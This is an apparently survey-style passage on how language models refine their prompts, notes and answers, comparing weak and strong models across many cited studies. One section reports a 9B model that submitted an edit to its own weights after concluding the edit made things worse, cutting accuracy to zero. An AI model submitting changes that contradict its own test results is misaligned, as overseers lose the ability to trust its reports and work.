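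An instruction can also be too specific. In an example from Lu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B had to find the smallest sphere that holds four balls of radius 1. It put three balls on a plane with the fourth on top and got a radius of 1 + √2, or about 2.41. An evolved prompt included advice to consider placing objects at the corners of regular solids, and gave the ratio √(3/8) for the distance from a tetrahedron's centre to its corners. With this prompt, the model found the correct radius of 1 + √6/2, or about 2.22. The ratio is correct and settled this problem, but few other problems need it, so its $s$ in the formula above is tiny.

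### Notes and skills that models write for themselves

A model can also build up its instructions as it works. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a model keeps notes while answering a series of questions. After each answer, the same model judges whether its approach was sound and adds, revises or deletes notes, which go into the prompt for later questions. The model has no labels to check against, so only its own judgement keeps bad advice out of the notes.

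The gains for large models were sometimes very large. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of these puzzles with a simple prompt and 99% with notes. Early in the series, it wrote a short program that tries every combination, saved it in its notes, and reused it. With the same detailed instructions but empty notes, it solved 19%, so the notes account for most of the gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely improved on this game, from 12% to 14%, because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand. But on AIME 2024, its score rose from 23% to 50% of the 30 problems.

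Smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini gained little. Suzgun and colleagues say this is because these models produce too few correct solutions to fill the notes with good strategies, and because they are bad at improving what they have stored.

The first reason can matter even if the small model judges its work as well as the large one does. With the acceptance rates from the earlier filtering example (80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones), 62% of the stored solutions are correct for a model that is right half the time, but only 15% are correct for one that is right 10% of the time. The weaker model then answers every later question using mostly bad advice. A low starting score doesn't rule out improvement, though. GPT-4o was at first no better than Claude at the Game of 24, but it came across a method that works on every puzzle.

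For agents, such notes often take the form of skills, which are written procedures for a kind of task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much skills help. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, the test covered 86 tasks and seven combinations of agent and model. Each agent worked without skills, with skills prepared for it, and with skills it wrote itself. Self-written skills lowered the average result by 1.3 points compared with no skills. The survey concludes that models can't yet reliably write the kind of procedures they benefit from reading.

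That average may hide differences between the seven combinations, so it doesn't show whether stronger models wrote better skills. The comparison also doesn't require a model to study its failures before it writes, so it tests writing instructions more than learning from errors. Even with well-prepared skills, results got worse on 16 of 84 tasks, and on one by 39.3 points. The survey links the worst cases to tasks that the model already did well, where the skill gave conflicting advice.

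Later scores on the benchmark may not be comparable with these. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) uses version 1.1, which has 87 tasks. Only 79 of them appear in an earlier set of 86, and some of those have new instructions or environments.

### Guidance that another model writes

Two methods from 2026 make the step from single errors to a general rule more explicit. In both, a different model can write the guidance for a small solver.

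Singh and colleagues count errors instead of relying on the critic's impression of which ones are common. The solver answers each practice question five times. The critic reads the failures in batches of six, finds the first mistake in each and assigns it to a category, creating a new category only when none fits. The program drops any category that occurs in just one question and keeps the ten with the most failures. For each of these, the critic writes a description, some advice, and a wrong and a right example. All of this goes into the prompt at once, with no further rounds of testing. The count estimates $s$ in the formula.

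GPT-4.1 wrote all the guidance. Over six benchmarks, the guidance raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini from 66.1% to 69.1% and that of the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 from 74.2% to 77.5%. GEPA with the same critic reached 67.7% and 75.9%, and used about three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). The guidance improved both models by almost the same number of points, although DeepSeek-V3.1 had fewer errors left to fix. Both models gained the most on a logic benchmark, where they improved by six to seven points.

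The length of the guidance mattered more than whether the errors were sorted into categories. Singh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on the logic benchmark and AIME, where the full method averaged 66.6% and the original prompt 62.4%. When the critic worked from ten unsorted failures, the average was 65.3%. When it wrote only a line or two per category, the average fell to 64.4%, and the gain over the original prompt disappeared on AIME. These scores come from the same questions that supplied the errors, so they don't show how well the guidance generalises.

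Much of the advice for AIME, such as double-checking each step of the algebra or not trusting a pattern without proof, is also something a critic could write without seeing any errors. That may be why it helps less on AIME than on the logic benchmark.

The other method works on single answers. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critique with a template, which is a general description of the task's variables, constraints and problem type. The model writes the template after its first answer, then answers again with the template in the prompt. In a variant for small models, the solver also receives a template written by GPT-4o-mini. Wan and colleagues picked one of these templates at random for each task and used it for every question in that task, so it works like a standing instruction.

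| First answer → own template → with GPT-4o-mini's template | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 8% → 11% → 42% | 19% → 64% → 100% |
| Sorting words | 14% → 66% → 49% | 75% → 99% → 100% |
| Checkmate in one move | 3% → 4% → 11% | 8% → 3% → 39% |
| AIME 2024 | 20% → 20% → 23% | 33% → 37% → 47% |
| AIME 2025 | 10% → 10% → 13% | 3% → 17% → 23% |
| Average | 11% → 22% → 28% | 28% → 44% → 62% |

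Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B both improved with their own templates. An ordinary Self-Refine round left Qwen2.5-7B's average unchanged and raised Llama-3.3-70B's by only 4 points. Stronger models didn't gain more from their own templates. GPT-4o-mini gained 24 points and GPT-4o gained 17, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which started at about 70%, gained 5 and 3.

The borrowed template helped in nine of the ten cases, but perhaps not because a stronger model wrote it. GPT-4o-mini's first answers averaged 30%, hardly better than Llama-3.3-70B's 28%. Wan and colleagues also chose the template from cases where GPT-4o-mini had corrected a wrong answer, and identifying those cases takes a correctness signal. They did not select the solvers' own templates this way. A fairer comparison would give each solver one of its own templates that had already led to a successful correction.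 Qwen2.5-7B's word-sorting results suggest that this could work, since its own templates, even without selection, beat the borrowed one by 17 points.

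## Whether a model can act on a correct explanation

Good feedback helps a solver only if the solver can use it. In the programming experiment by Olausson and colleagues, about 60% of Code Llama 13B's repairs still failed when GPT-4 explained the errors. To study how well a solver uses feedback, researchers give it the best feedback they can, usually written with knowledge of the right answer, and count the errors that remain.

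### Revising with and without a list of faults

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets every item. Each model wrote an answer and could then revise it up to four times. In one condition, the model got no feedback and decided when to stop. In the other, each revision request listed the items that the last answer had failed.

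| Answers that pass | First answer | After unaided revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.5% | 0.2% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 6.9% | 70.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4% | 10.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.5% | 8.6% | 88.1% |
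| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.5% | 18.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

Without feedback, scores barely changed. The 11 closed reasoning models' scores changed by −0.8 to +2.6 points, and 18 of the other 23 models got worse, by up to 2.5 points. Law was an exception, with gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after its first answer, and in the example Lee and colleagues print, it mostly confirmed what it had already written.

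When told which items they had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% after two revisions, and the smallest models improved much less. The small models may have acted on more of the feedback than their scores show, because an answer that meets nine items out of ten still fails.

The ability to use feedback also seems partly separate from the ability to answer well at first. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B all started between 8.1% and 8.5%, but with guidance their final scores ranged from 70.5% to 93.3%. GPT-5 had the second-best first answers of all 34 models but finished behind Qwen2.5-72B. Size doesn't reliably predict how well a model uses feedback either. Lee and colleagues write that most open models with at least 70 billion weights passed 90%, but in their results only DeepSeek-R1 did.

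In another test, the model saw the whole checklist but wasn't told which items it had failed. Llama-3.1-70B then reached 48.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.8%, each roughly two-thirds of the way from its unaided score to its guided one. So most of the benefit came from knowing what the answer had to contain, much as a clearer statement of the task accounted for part of Self-Refine's gain on required concepts. Most of the checklists were written from a reference answer, so an item can give away part of the solution, and some of the improvement may have come from copying it.

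When the feedback named only half of the checklist items, models dealt with those but still struggled with the rest, and they seldom identified what else was missing.

### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

Even strong models don't make full use of good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three large Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, on nine tasks. When a model got a question wrong, it received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and their feedback in the prompt.

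The researchers compared three grades of feedback:

- The solver is told only that its answer is wrong.
- The solver sees the right answer, and a worked solution if there is one, and writes its own account of the error.
- GPT-4.1 mini writes the account from the same information.

A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The comparison of different grades of feedback covered only the Llama models, and better feedback helped all of them. On AIME 2024, Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that it was wrong. Llama-3.3-70B also gained 26.7 points and Llama-4-Scout gained 33.3, so the gains ranged from eight to ten problems out of 30. On GPQA, the three models gained between 6.6 and 13.1 points.

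Scores usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, which is the score a solver would get if it acted on all the feedback it received. The target can be below 100% because some of the explanations were faulty. After ten rounds, even the best models were still 15% to 25% below the target on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA.

On multiple-choice questions, the models often repeated one or two options that had already been rejected. This is odd because, on a question with four options, a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt, even if it used nothing else in the feedback.

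Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause and mostly ruled things out:

- Confidence: how sure a model was of its first answer didn't predict whether it would correct it.
- Familiarity: models were no more stubborn about well-known subjects, measured by views of their Wikipedia pages.
- Complexity: the number of reasoning steps a problem needed had little to do with it.
- The questions themselves: different models got stuck on different ones.

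Making the output more random barely helped. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried helped more, so repetition is part of the problem, but scores still fell short of the target.

For the questions that the two Claude versions never solved, o4-mini classified the failures by cause. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", depending on the task and the version, and most of the rest to poor feedback. The label "feedback resistance" is a bit misleading because it covers any failure to incorporate clear and accurate feedback, even when the solver tried to follow the advice but couldn't do the mathematics.

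These results show that a strong model can be given a good explanation and still not use it. None of the solvers was small, so the results are not evidence that weak models use feedback worse than strong ones.

### Repairing programs from test results

*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, with two models without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model had up to ten attempts at each of the 32 programming problems that the four models had failed most often. After a failure, the model saw either the error message or a test case with the expected and actual output. If the program was too slow, the model was told only that and asked for a more efficient algorithm.

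The reasoning models kept solving more problems round after round, while the other two often stopped improving after one or two rounds. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same number of weights, so size can't explain the difference. The next table shows how often a better Python program followed a failed one.

| Model | After a wrong output | After running too slowly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 of 75 (60%) | 6 of 39 (15%) |
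| o4-mini | 34 of 65 (52%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 of 210 (29%) | 6 of 42 (14%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 53 of 222 (24%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

"Better" here means that the next program passed more test cases, even if it didn't solve the problem. The table counts every failed attempt, so a problem that a model never solves can appear up to ten times, which lowers the rates of models that got stuck.

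Zhang and Kothari didn't compare these repairs with fresh attempts made without feedback. Some of the reasoning models' lead could therefore come from being better at programming, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 84% of a broader set of problems in one attempt and DeepSeek-V3 solved 72%. But DeepSeek-R1 didn't start ahead on the 32 hard problems, where it had solved none in a single Python attempt and DeepSeek-V3 had solved three.

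In one task, o4-mini used this kind of feedback to correct its program over two revisions. The program had to find the lowest cost of making all the numbers in a list equal, given one price for raising a single number by 1 and another for raising two numbers by 1 each. For the list 55, 52, 29, 11 and prices of 18 and 2, the first program returned 122, the cost of raising every number to 63. Raising them to 62 costs only 118. The feedback gave only the two totals, but o4-mini correctly inferred that its program was considering too few target values, and added some. The second program failed on another list, where it chose 61 instead of the best target, which was again 62. The third tried more of the neighbouring values and passed every test.

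DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve a problem called "Longest Special Path II". All ten of its programs were too slow. It received this feedback each time but never found the faster algorithm it needed.

### When the model lacks the skill

A model can be unable to follow advice even when the advice is correct. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe such a limit in *Knowing How to Edit*. Their method rewrites the prompt for each question, guided by a small model trained to predict which prompts will work. They tested the rewritten prompts on GPT-4o and on two Llama models with 8 billion weights each.

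On MATH500, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 81% to 86% with the new prompts. The 8B models started at 31% and 36%, but Chen and colleagues don't report their scores with the new prompts. They say that most of these models' errors occur because the models can't do the symbolic calculations, and that no prompt can change this. The explanation is plausible, since a reminder to expand the brackets carefully doesn't help a model that can't expand them, but readers would need the omitted scores to check it.

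The same 8B models did well when they were capable of the task. On classifying legal definitions, they gained 15 and 13 points, while GPT-4o gained 7. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, they started four and five points behind GPT-4o, and each gained five from better prompts. These figures don't quite support Chen and colleagues' claim that on every dataset the gap between models is much larger than any gain from prompt optimization. So the limit seems to apply to particular skills and not to small models in general.

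Strong models can also have trouble acting on a correct explanation. In *Feedback Friction*, both versions of Claude learned to multiply five-digit numbers almost perfectly after a few rounds of feedback. When the multiplication was in base 16 instead, no model scored above 20% after ten rounds. The explanations were also worse on this task, but the models scored below even a target lowered to account for that.

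### When the model ignores the lesson

A model may have the skill to follow advice but still ignore it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this by altering what agents had stored from earlier tasks. The stored material included raw experience (full records of successful attempts) and condensed experience (short lessons drawn from successes and failures). Most self-refinement produces text of the condensed kind.

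If an agent relies on a lesson, corrupting the lesson should change what the agent does. The researchers emptied the lessons, garbled them, or replaced them with irrelevant ones or strings of meaningless symbols, and they did similar things to the raw records. Across four systems, including Dynamic Cheatsheet, corrupting the records usually hurt performance a lot, while corrupting the lessons usually made little difference.

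In ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons, removing the lessons section from the prompt lowered the success rate on all four kinds of web task. Filling the section with symbols barely lowered it, and some of the corrupted versions did slightly better than the original. Much of the benefit seems to have come from having a block of text there, whatever the text was. Anyone who only compared an agent with lessons to one without them would wrongly attribute that gain to the lessons' content.

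An agent can be right to ignore a lesson. Zhao and colleagues found that many lessons were vague, and replacing vague advice with nonsense loses nothing. To tell whether the agent ignored the lessons or the lessons just had nothing useful in them, they measured how much each part of the prompt influenced the output of Qwen3-32B. The lessons had little influence whether they were intact or corrupted, while the record of the current task had much more. On questions that mainly test knowledge, corrupting the raw records often made little difference either, presumably because the models could answer from what they knew.

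This may also help explain why some notes work so well. GPT-4o's notes for the Game of 24 contained a working program that it could rerun unchanged. A general principle is harder to use, because the model has to recognise when the principle applies and turn it into a next step.

This insensitivity apparently doesn't explain why weak models gain less. Among six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, the larger ones did better overall but were just as insensitive to their lessons. Each model wrote its own lessons, so the larger models' lessons should have been more worth following. Much stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern.

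Lessons cause different kinds of failure in different models. Zhao and colleagues looked at web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In 61% to 87% of these failures by Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, depending on the type of task, the lesson distracted the agent from what the user wanted. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the share was 19% to 45%, and it more often jumped to a conclusion or relied on an outdated assumption. These are shares of the failures, so they don't show which model failed more often.

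### When the model disregards its own tests

The clearest case of a weak model failing to act on evidence comes from an experiment on weights instead of prompts. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) asked four Qwen3.5 models to improve their mathematics by editing their own weights directly, without training. Each model could write code, run itself up to 20 times, and compare its edited and unedited versions on the same practice problems. It was told to submit an edit only if the edit clearly reduced its main failure, running out of space before finishing an answer, without lowering accuracy.

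| Model | Tests of its edits | What it did with the results |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0 | Made no edit |
| 4B | 17 | Kept adding edits that failed, then withdrew them all at the end |
| 9B | 18 | Submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to 0% |
| 27B, first session | 5 | Withdrew an edit that missed the required standard |
| 27B, second session | 15 | Submitted an edit that its tests favoured, which raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% |

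In all 17 of the 4B model's tests, its unedited version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and its edited version solved none. Despite this clear evidence that its edits did harm, the model responded by changing more of its weights. The 9B model tested its edits only on questions that it already got wrong, so its tests couldn't reveal a loss of accuracy. It still concluded that its changes "made things worse or had no effect", but submitted them anyway.

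The 27B model's edits often failed too. After several lowered its score, it dropped them, reconsidered which layer to change, and found a small edit that did better in all three tests. Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions with the 27B model, in which the program checked each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. The best of these edits added 6.6 points on new problems.

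Editing weights is much harder than editing a prompt, and a bad edit does far more damage, so these results may not carry over to prompts. They also come from very few sessions: the 2B, 4B and 9B models each had one complete session on their own weights. The 27B model's successful session in the table used a shorter limit on answers, which left it time for more tests. One bad session for the 9B model doesn't show that it would always behave this way.

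If weaker models do tend to disregard test results, prompt refinement can guard against this by having the program, rather than the model, control which revisions are kept. GEPA does this, which may partly explain why Qwen3 8B could improve its own prompts. Loops that leave the decision to the model, such as Dynamic Cheatsheet, lack this protection.

### Training models to revise

If acting on feedback is a skill, training might teach it. In *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2023) tried this with LLaMA-7B, a small model that was bad at revising its answers. When they trained it on examples of Codex, a model 25 times larger, correcting its own mistakes, LLaMA performed worse than when they trained it on correct solutions alone. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the two models making different mistakes. LLaMA made errors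 in basic calculation and copying, so it was trained on corrections of errors that weren't its own.

TriPosT starts from LLaMA's own attempts. A larger model or a script comments on the first wrong step, and a larger model writes an improved attempt. The program keeps the corrections that succeed, mixes in answers that needed no correction, and trains LLaMA on the result. This cycle runs three times. The proportion of corrections matters because a model trained on too many of them starts changing answers that are already right.

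| Accuracy of LLaMA-7B after training on | Correct solutions | Also Codex's self-corrections | TriPosT | Points that came from revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 16.8% | 11.7% | 22.5% | 1.7 |
| Sorting words | 28.5% | 19.3% | 29.8% | 2.4 |
| Dates | 29.9% | 24.7% | 37.0% | 3.3 |
| Logical deduction | 45.8% | 41.7% | 48.4% | 8.9 |

The last column shows how much of TriPosT's accuracy came from answers that LLaMA revised, which is a small part except on logical deduction. On arithmetic and dates, most of the improvement came from answers that were right without revision, so the training seems to have taught LLaMA the task at least as much as how to revise.

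Later methods often use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training favours the outputs that score well. SCoRe, an early example by Kumar and colleagues (2024), applies it to attempts that span several turns. A review in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning makes self-correction usable and imitating examples does not. This seems too strong, because imitating a few thousand examples from reasoning models removed most of Llama-3.1-8B's self-correction blind spot.

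*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports that training models on written critiques made them better critics and less likely to change right answers into wrong ones. Critiques by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 worked better than the model's own. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) reports that in every setting tested, agents learned more from corrected actions when these came with an explanation of the mistake. Explaining an error and avoiding it therefore seem to be related skills, and practice at one can improve the other.

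Because the training doesn't add any weights, these successes suggest that small models fail to act on feedback partly because they have had little practice at it. But training can also teach the task itself, as it did for LLaMA, and a model that gets better at arithmetic will follow advice about arithmetic more easily.

*MM-ReCoder* (2026) offers cleaner evidence, because in one experiment a model got better at writing code but worse at revising it. The task was to write code that reproduces a chart. Training on 160,000 single-attempt examples made the model better at this, but when asked for a second attempt, it repeated the first more than 80% of the time. The researchers then trained it on 7,000 examples in which the second attempt was better than the first. The model started revising again, but its revisions weren't reliably improvements, so the researchers added reinforcement learning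 over both attempts. The model's size hadn't changed and its coding had improved, so neither size nor a lack of coding skill can explain why it stopped revising.

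## Results that run the other way, and other explanations

In some experiments, weaker models gained more from refinement than stronger ones. Other experiments give reason to doubt that error analysis produced the gains.

### Weaker models that corrected more of their errors

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested three models on 500 of the more complex problems in GSM8K, then gave each model its own incorrect solutions and asked it to check every step and correct any errors. DeepSeek-Chat was by far the most accurate of the three, but it corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox.

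| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Errors it judged to be wrong | 17 of 30 (56.7%) | 137 of 168 (81.5%) | 15 of 148 (10.1%) |
| Errors corrected in one review | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 43 of 148 (29.1%) |
| Corrected with a hint about the location | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 26 of 168 (15.5%) | 19 of 148 (12.8%) |
| Corrected in up to three rounds | 6 of 30 (20.0%) | 114 of 168 (67.9%) | 90 of 148 (60.8%) |

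Li's explanation, the error-depth hypothesis, is that weak models make many shallow errors in calculation, while strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which come from misreading the problem or reasoning about it wrongly. A model that wrote 7 × 8 = 54 will probably find the error on a second pass, but one that misread the question may well misread it again. The reported error types fit this hypothesis, since calculation accounted for 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

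The evidence for the paradox is weak, however. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the 95% interval for its correction rate after one round of review runs from 6% to 35%. GPT-3.5's interval, from 20% to 34%, lies inside it. With three more corrections, DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5. The gap after three rounds is too large to be chance, but it may have a simpler cause than error depth. That possibility is covered in the discussion of second attempts below.

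Li also retested only the wrong answers, so the study can't show how many right answers a review would have turned into wrong ones. GPT-3.5 had 332 right answers, and if the same request had made 45 of them (14%) wrong, its net gain would have been zero. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) suggests this is a real risk. On HotpotQA questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most of a model's sampled answers were wrong, but it often did harm when half or more were right. Leaving out the right answers also makes Li's detection rates hard to interpret, because a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

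The error types are uncertain too, since each model labelled its own errors. DeepSeek's figures of 44%, 33% and 22% can't be shares of all 30 of its errors, though they would fit four, three and two errors out of nine. Claude 3 Haiku attributed only 37% of its errors to calculation, yet it corrected slightly more of them than GPT-3.5 did, the opposite of what the hypothesis would predict.

Li's abstract states that hints about the location of the error hurt all three models, but DeepSeek, the strongest, corrected eight errors with a hint and five without. That difference could easily be luck. Each model wrote its own hints, so a wrong guess about the location could have misled the weaker two. In earlier work by Tyen and colleagues, PaLM 2 corrected more of its errors when it was given the true location. Other researchers have begun to cite the paradox without these caveats, as in *Which Answer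 Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026).

It could still be true that a strong model's remaining errors are harder to correct. That would fit with what An and colleagues found, which is that GPT-4 corrected a much smaller share of its own errors than of Llama-2-70B's.

### When an outside model writes the prompts

In 2025, Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus, a forecasting website, searched for prompts that would improve the forecasts of three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts for all three, with help from the AI search tool Perplexity. Gemini started with 25 prompts, then kept changing and combining the five that scored best on 112 practice questions until it had tried 100. When it changed a prompt, it had access to the reasoning behind that prompt's worst forecasts. Wilson then tested the best few prompts on 230 other questions.

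The score measures how close a model's probabilities come to those of the Metaculus community. A model that answers 50% to everything scores 0, and one that matches the community scores 38.8. Confident mistakes lower the score a lot. The table gives 90% intervals.

| | Standard prompt | Better of two optimized prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 |
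| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

The weakest model, GPT-4.1-nano, gained the most, GPT-4.1 gained a moderate amount, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse. Part of GPT-4.1-nano's gain may have been easy to get because it started out worse than a model that always answers 50%. A prompt that only made it more cautious could have added about six points. Even after optimization, it scored below GPT-4.1 with the standard prompt.

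None of the three models analysed its own errors or wrote its own prompts, so this was not self-refinement, and the result doesn't conflict with the finding that weak models are bad at those steps. It suggests that a weak model can benefit from a good prompt written by a stronger model. *PromptTailor* (2025) reports the same pattern with a separate model trained to write prompts. For a compressed version of Mistral-7B, an AI judge preferred the optimized prompt's answer in 298 cases and the original prompt's answer in 103. The gain was smaller for the much stronger Llama-3-70B.

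Strength may not explain why prompts helped some of Wilson's models and not others, either. The two prompts found for GPT-4.1 also helped GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, which come from the same developer, but lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Wilson tentatively suggests that prompts transfer better between models from the same developer.

### Headroom

A strong model may gain little because it already does about as well as any prompt would allow. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, define this remaining room, or headroom, as

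$$H = s_{\text{max}} - s_{\text{base}}$$

Here $s_{\text{base}}$ is the model's present score and $s_{\text{max}}$ is the best score it could reach if only the text of the prompt changed. No prompt optimizer can gain more than $H$. Nobody can measure $s_{\text{max}}$ directly. Finding a better prompt proves that there was some headroom, but a search that finds none may have missed one that exists.

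An experiment with chess puzzles illustrates the problem. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran six prompt optimizers on eight models. Where a method needed new instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote them. The gains didn't follow strength:

| | Original prompt | Best optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.9% |
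| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | no improvement |

GPT-5.6 Luna failed two-thirds of the puzzles, so it had errors left to fix, but even the best prompt might have added almost nothing if the model lacked skill at chess. A failed search can't settle this, because the other rows show that an optimizer can miss better prompts. GEPA added only 0.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, while SIMBA, an optimizer whose prompts for this model consisted mostly of worked examples, added 7.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 17.6% with a prompt optimized for a weaker model, which was higher than its score with any prompt optimized for DeepSeek itself.

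Weak models can also have little headroom. Chen and colleagues argued that no prompt could give their 8B models the algebra that competition problems require. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), a prompt full of constraints helped GPT-4o the most, helped the weaker GPT-4o-mini moderately and harmed the stronger GPT-5. On this account, gains peak in mid-strength models, which have the skill but don't use it reliably.

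Headroom is therefore a plausible explanation for results like Wilson's, but a poor one for the more common finding that strong models gain more, because strong models usually have fewer errors left to fix. Headroom could explain that finding only on tasks where the weak models lack the necessary skill.

### Second attempts without analysis

In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) conclude that an explicit critique is especially useful for weaker models. In their loop, a model writes eight solutions to a math problem, reworks each one four times and takes a majority vote. They ran the loop with and without a step where the model criticises its solution before correcting it. The table shows what the critique added.

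| Points added by the critique | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| AMC (an easier school competition) | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| MATH500 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The 1.5B model gained more points than the 7B model on four of the five tests, but the differences are slight. On AIME, 3.3 points is a single problem. The 1.5B model also had many more errors to fix. With the critique, the 7B model's errors fell by a slightly larger proportion than the 1.5B model's on AMC, OlympiadBench and MATH500.

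The critique, a written analysis of errors, added little. On MATH500, the 1.5B model scored 29.4% with a majority vote over eight solutions, 55.6% after reworking them without a critique, and 58.0% after reworking them with one. Reworking without a critique therefore gave more than nine-tenths of the full improvement.

A second attempt can succeed just because it is another attempt. Suppose that a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ each time it tries. If it tries its failed problems again from scratch, the expected share it fixes is

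$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

A model with a 66% chance of solving each problem would fix 66% of its errors this way, while a model that always solves 94% of the problems and never solves the rest would fix none. Real models fall in between, but the example shows how re-solving alone could produce Li's paradox. GPT-3.5 may have corrected 68% of its errors in three rounds because many of them were on problems it could usually solve. Li acknowledges that some models may correct errors "accidentally" this way, but the study has no condition in which the models simply solve the problems again.

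Re-solving raises accuracy only if something keeps the model from redoing problems it got right. If it retries every problem, it gets $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$ of the previously correct ones wrong on average, where $p_i$ is its chance of solving problem $i$, and this is exactly as many as it fixes. A correctness signal prevents this loss, so retrying alone can raise accuracy, and experiments that use such a signal especially need a comparison with fresh attempts. Blind guessing gives a rough baseline for multiple-choice questions like those in Malik's LSAT study, but for open-ended answers researchers have to let the model try again.

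Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, worked out how to separate the possible sources of a gain. One model drafts an answer and another reviews it. They compare four scores:

- $x_1$: the first model's draft
- $x_2$: the reviewer's answer after reading the question and the draft
- $x_3$: the reviewer's answer to the question alone
- $x_4$: the reviewer's answer after reading the question and an empty draft, which has the right format but no relevant content

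The total gain then splits into three parts:

$$x_2 - x_1 = \underbrace{(x_3 - x_1)}_{\text{re-solving}} + \underbrace{(x_4 - x_3)}_{\text{scaffold}} + \underbrace{(x_2 - x_4)}_{\text{content}}$$

The scaffold effect is the benefit of being asked to review a draft and of the draft's format, while the content effect is the benefit of the draft's content.

On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini's drafts were right 33.3% of the time, and answers reviewed by Gemini Flash were right 87.4% of the time. But Gemini Flash scored 89.9% on its own and 90.4% with an empty draft, so re-solving accounts for 56.6 points of the change, the review scaffold for 0.5, and the drafts' content for −3.0, which is not significantly different from zero. On programming problems, empty drafts raised the reviewers' scores by 26 and 43 points over the question alone, and reviewers scored lower with real drafts by weaker models than with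 empty ones. When the roles were reversed, strong drafts usually helped weak reviewers.

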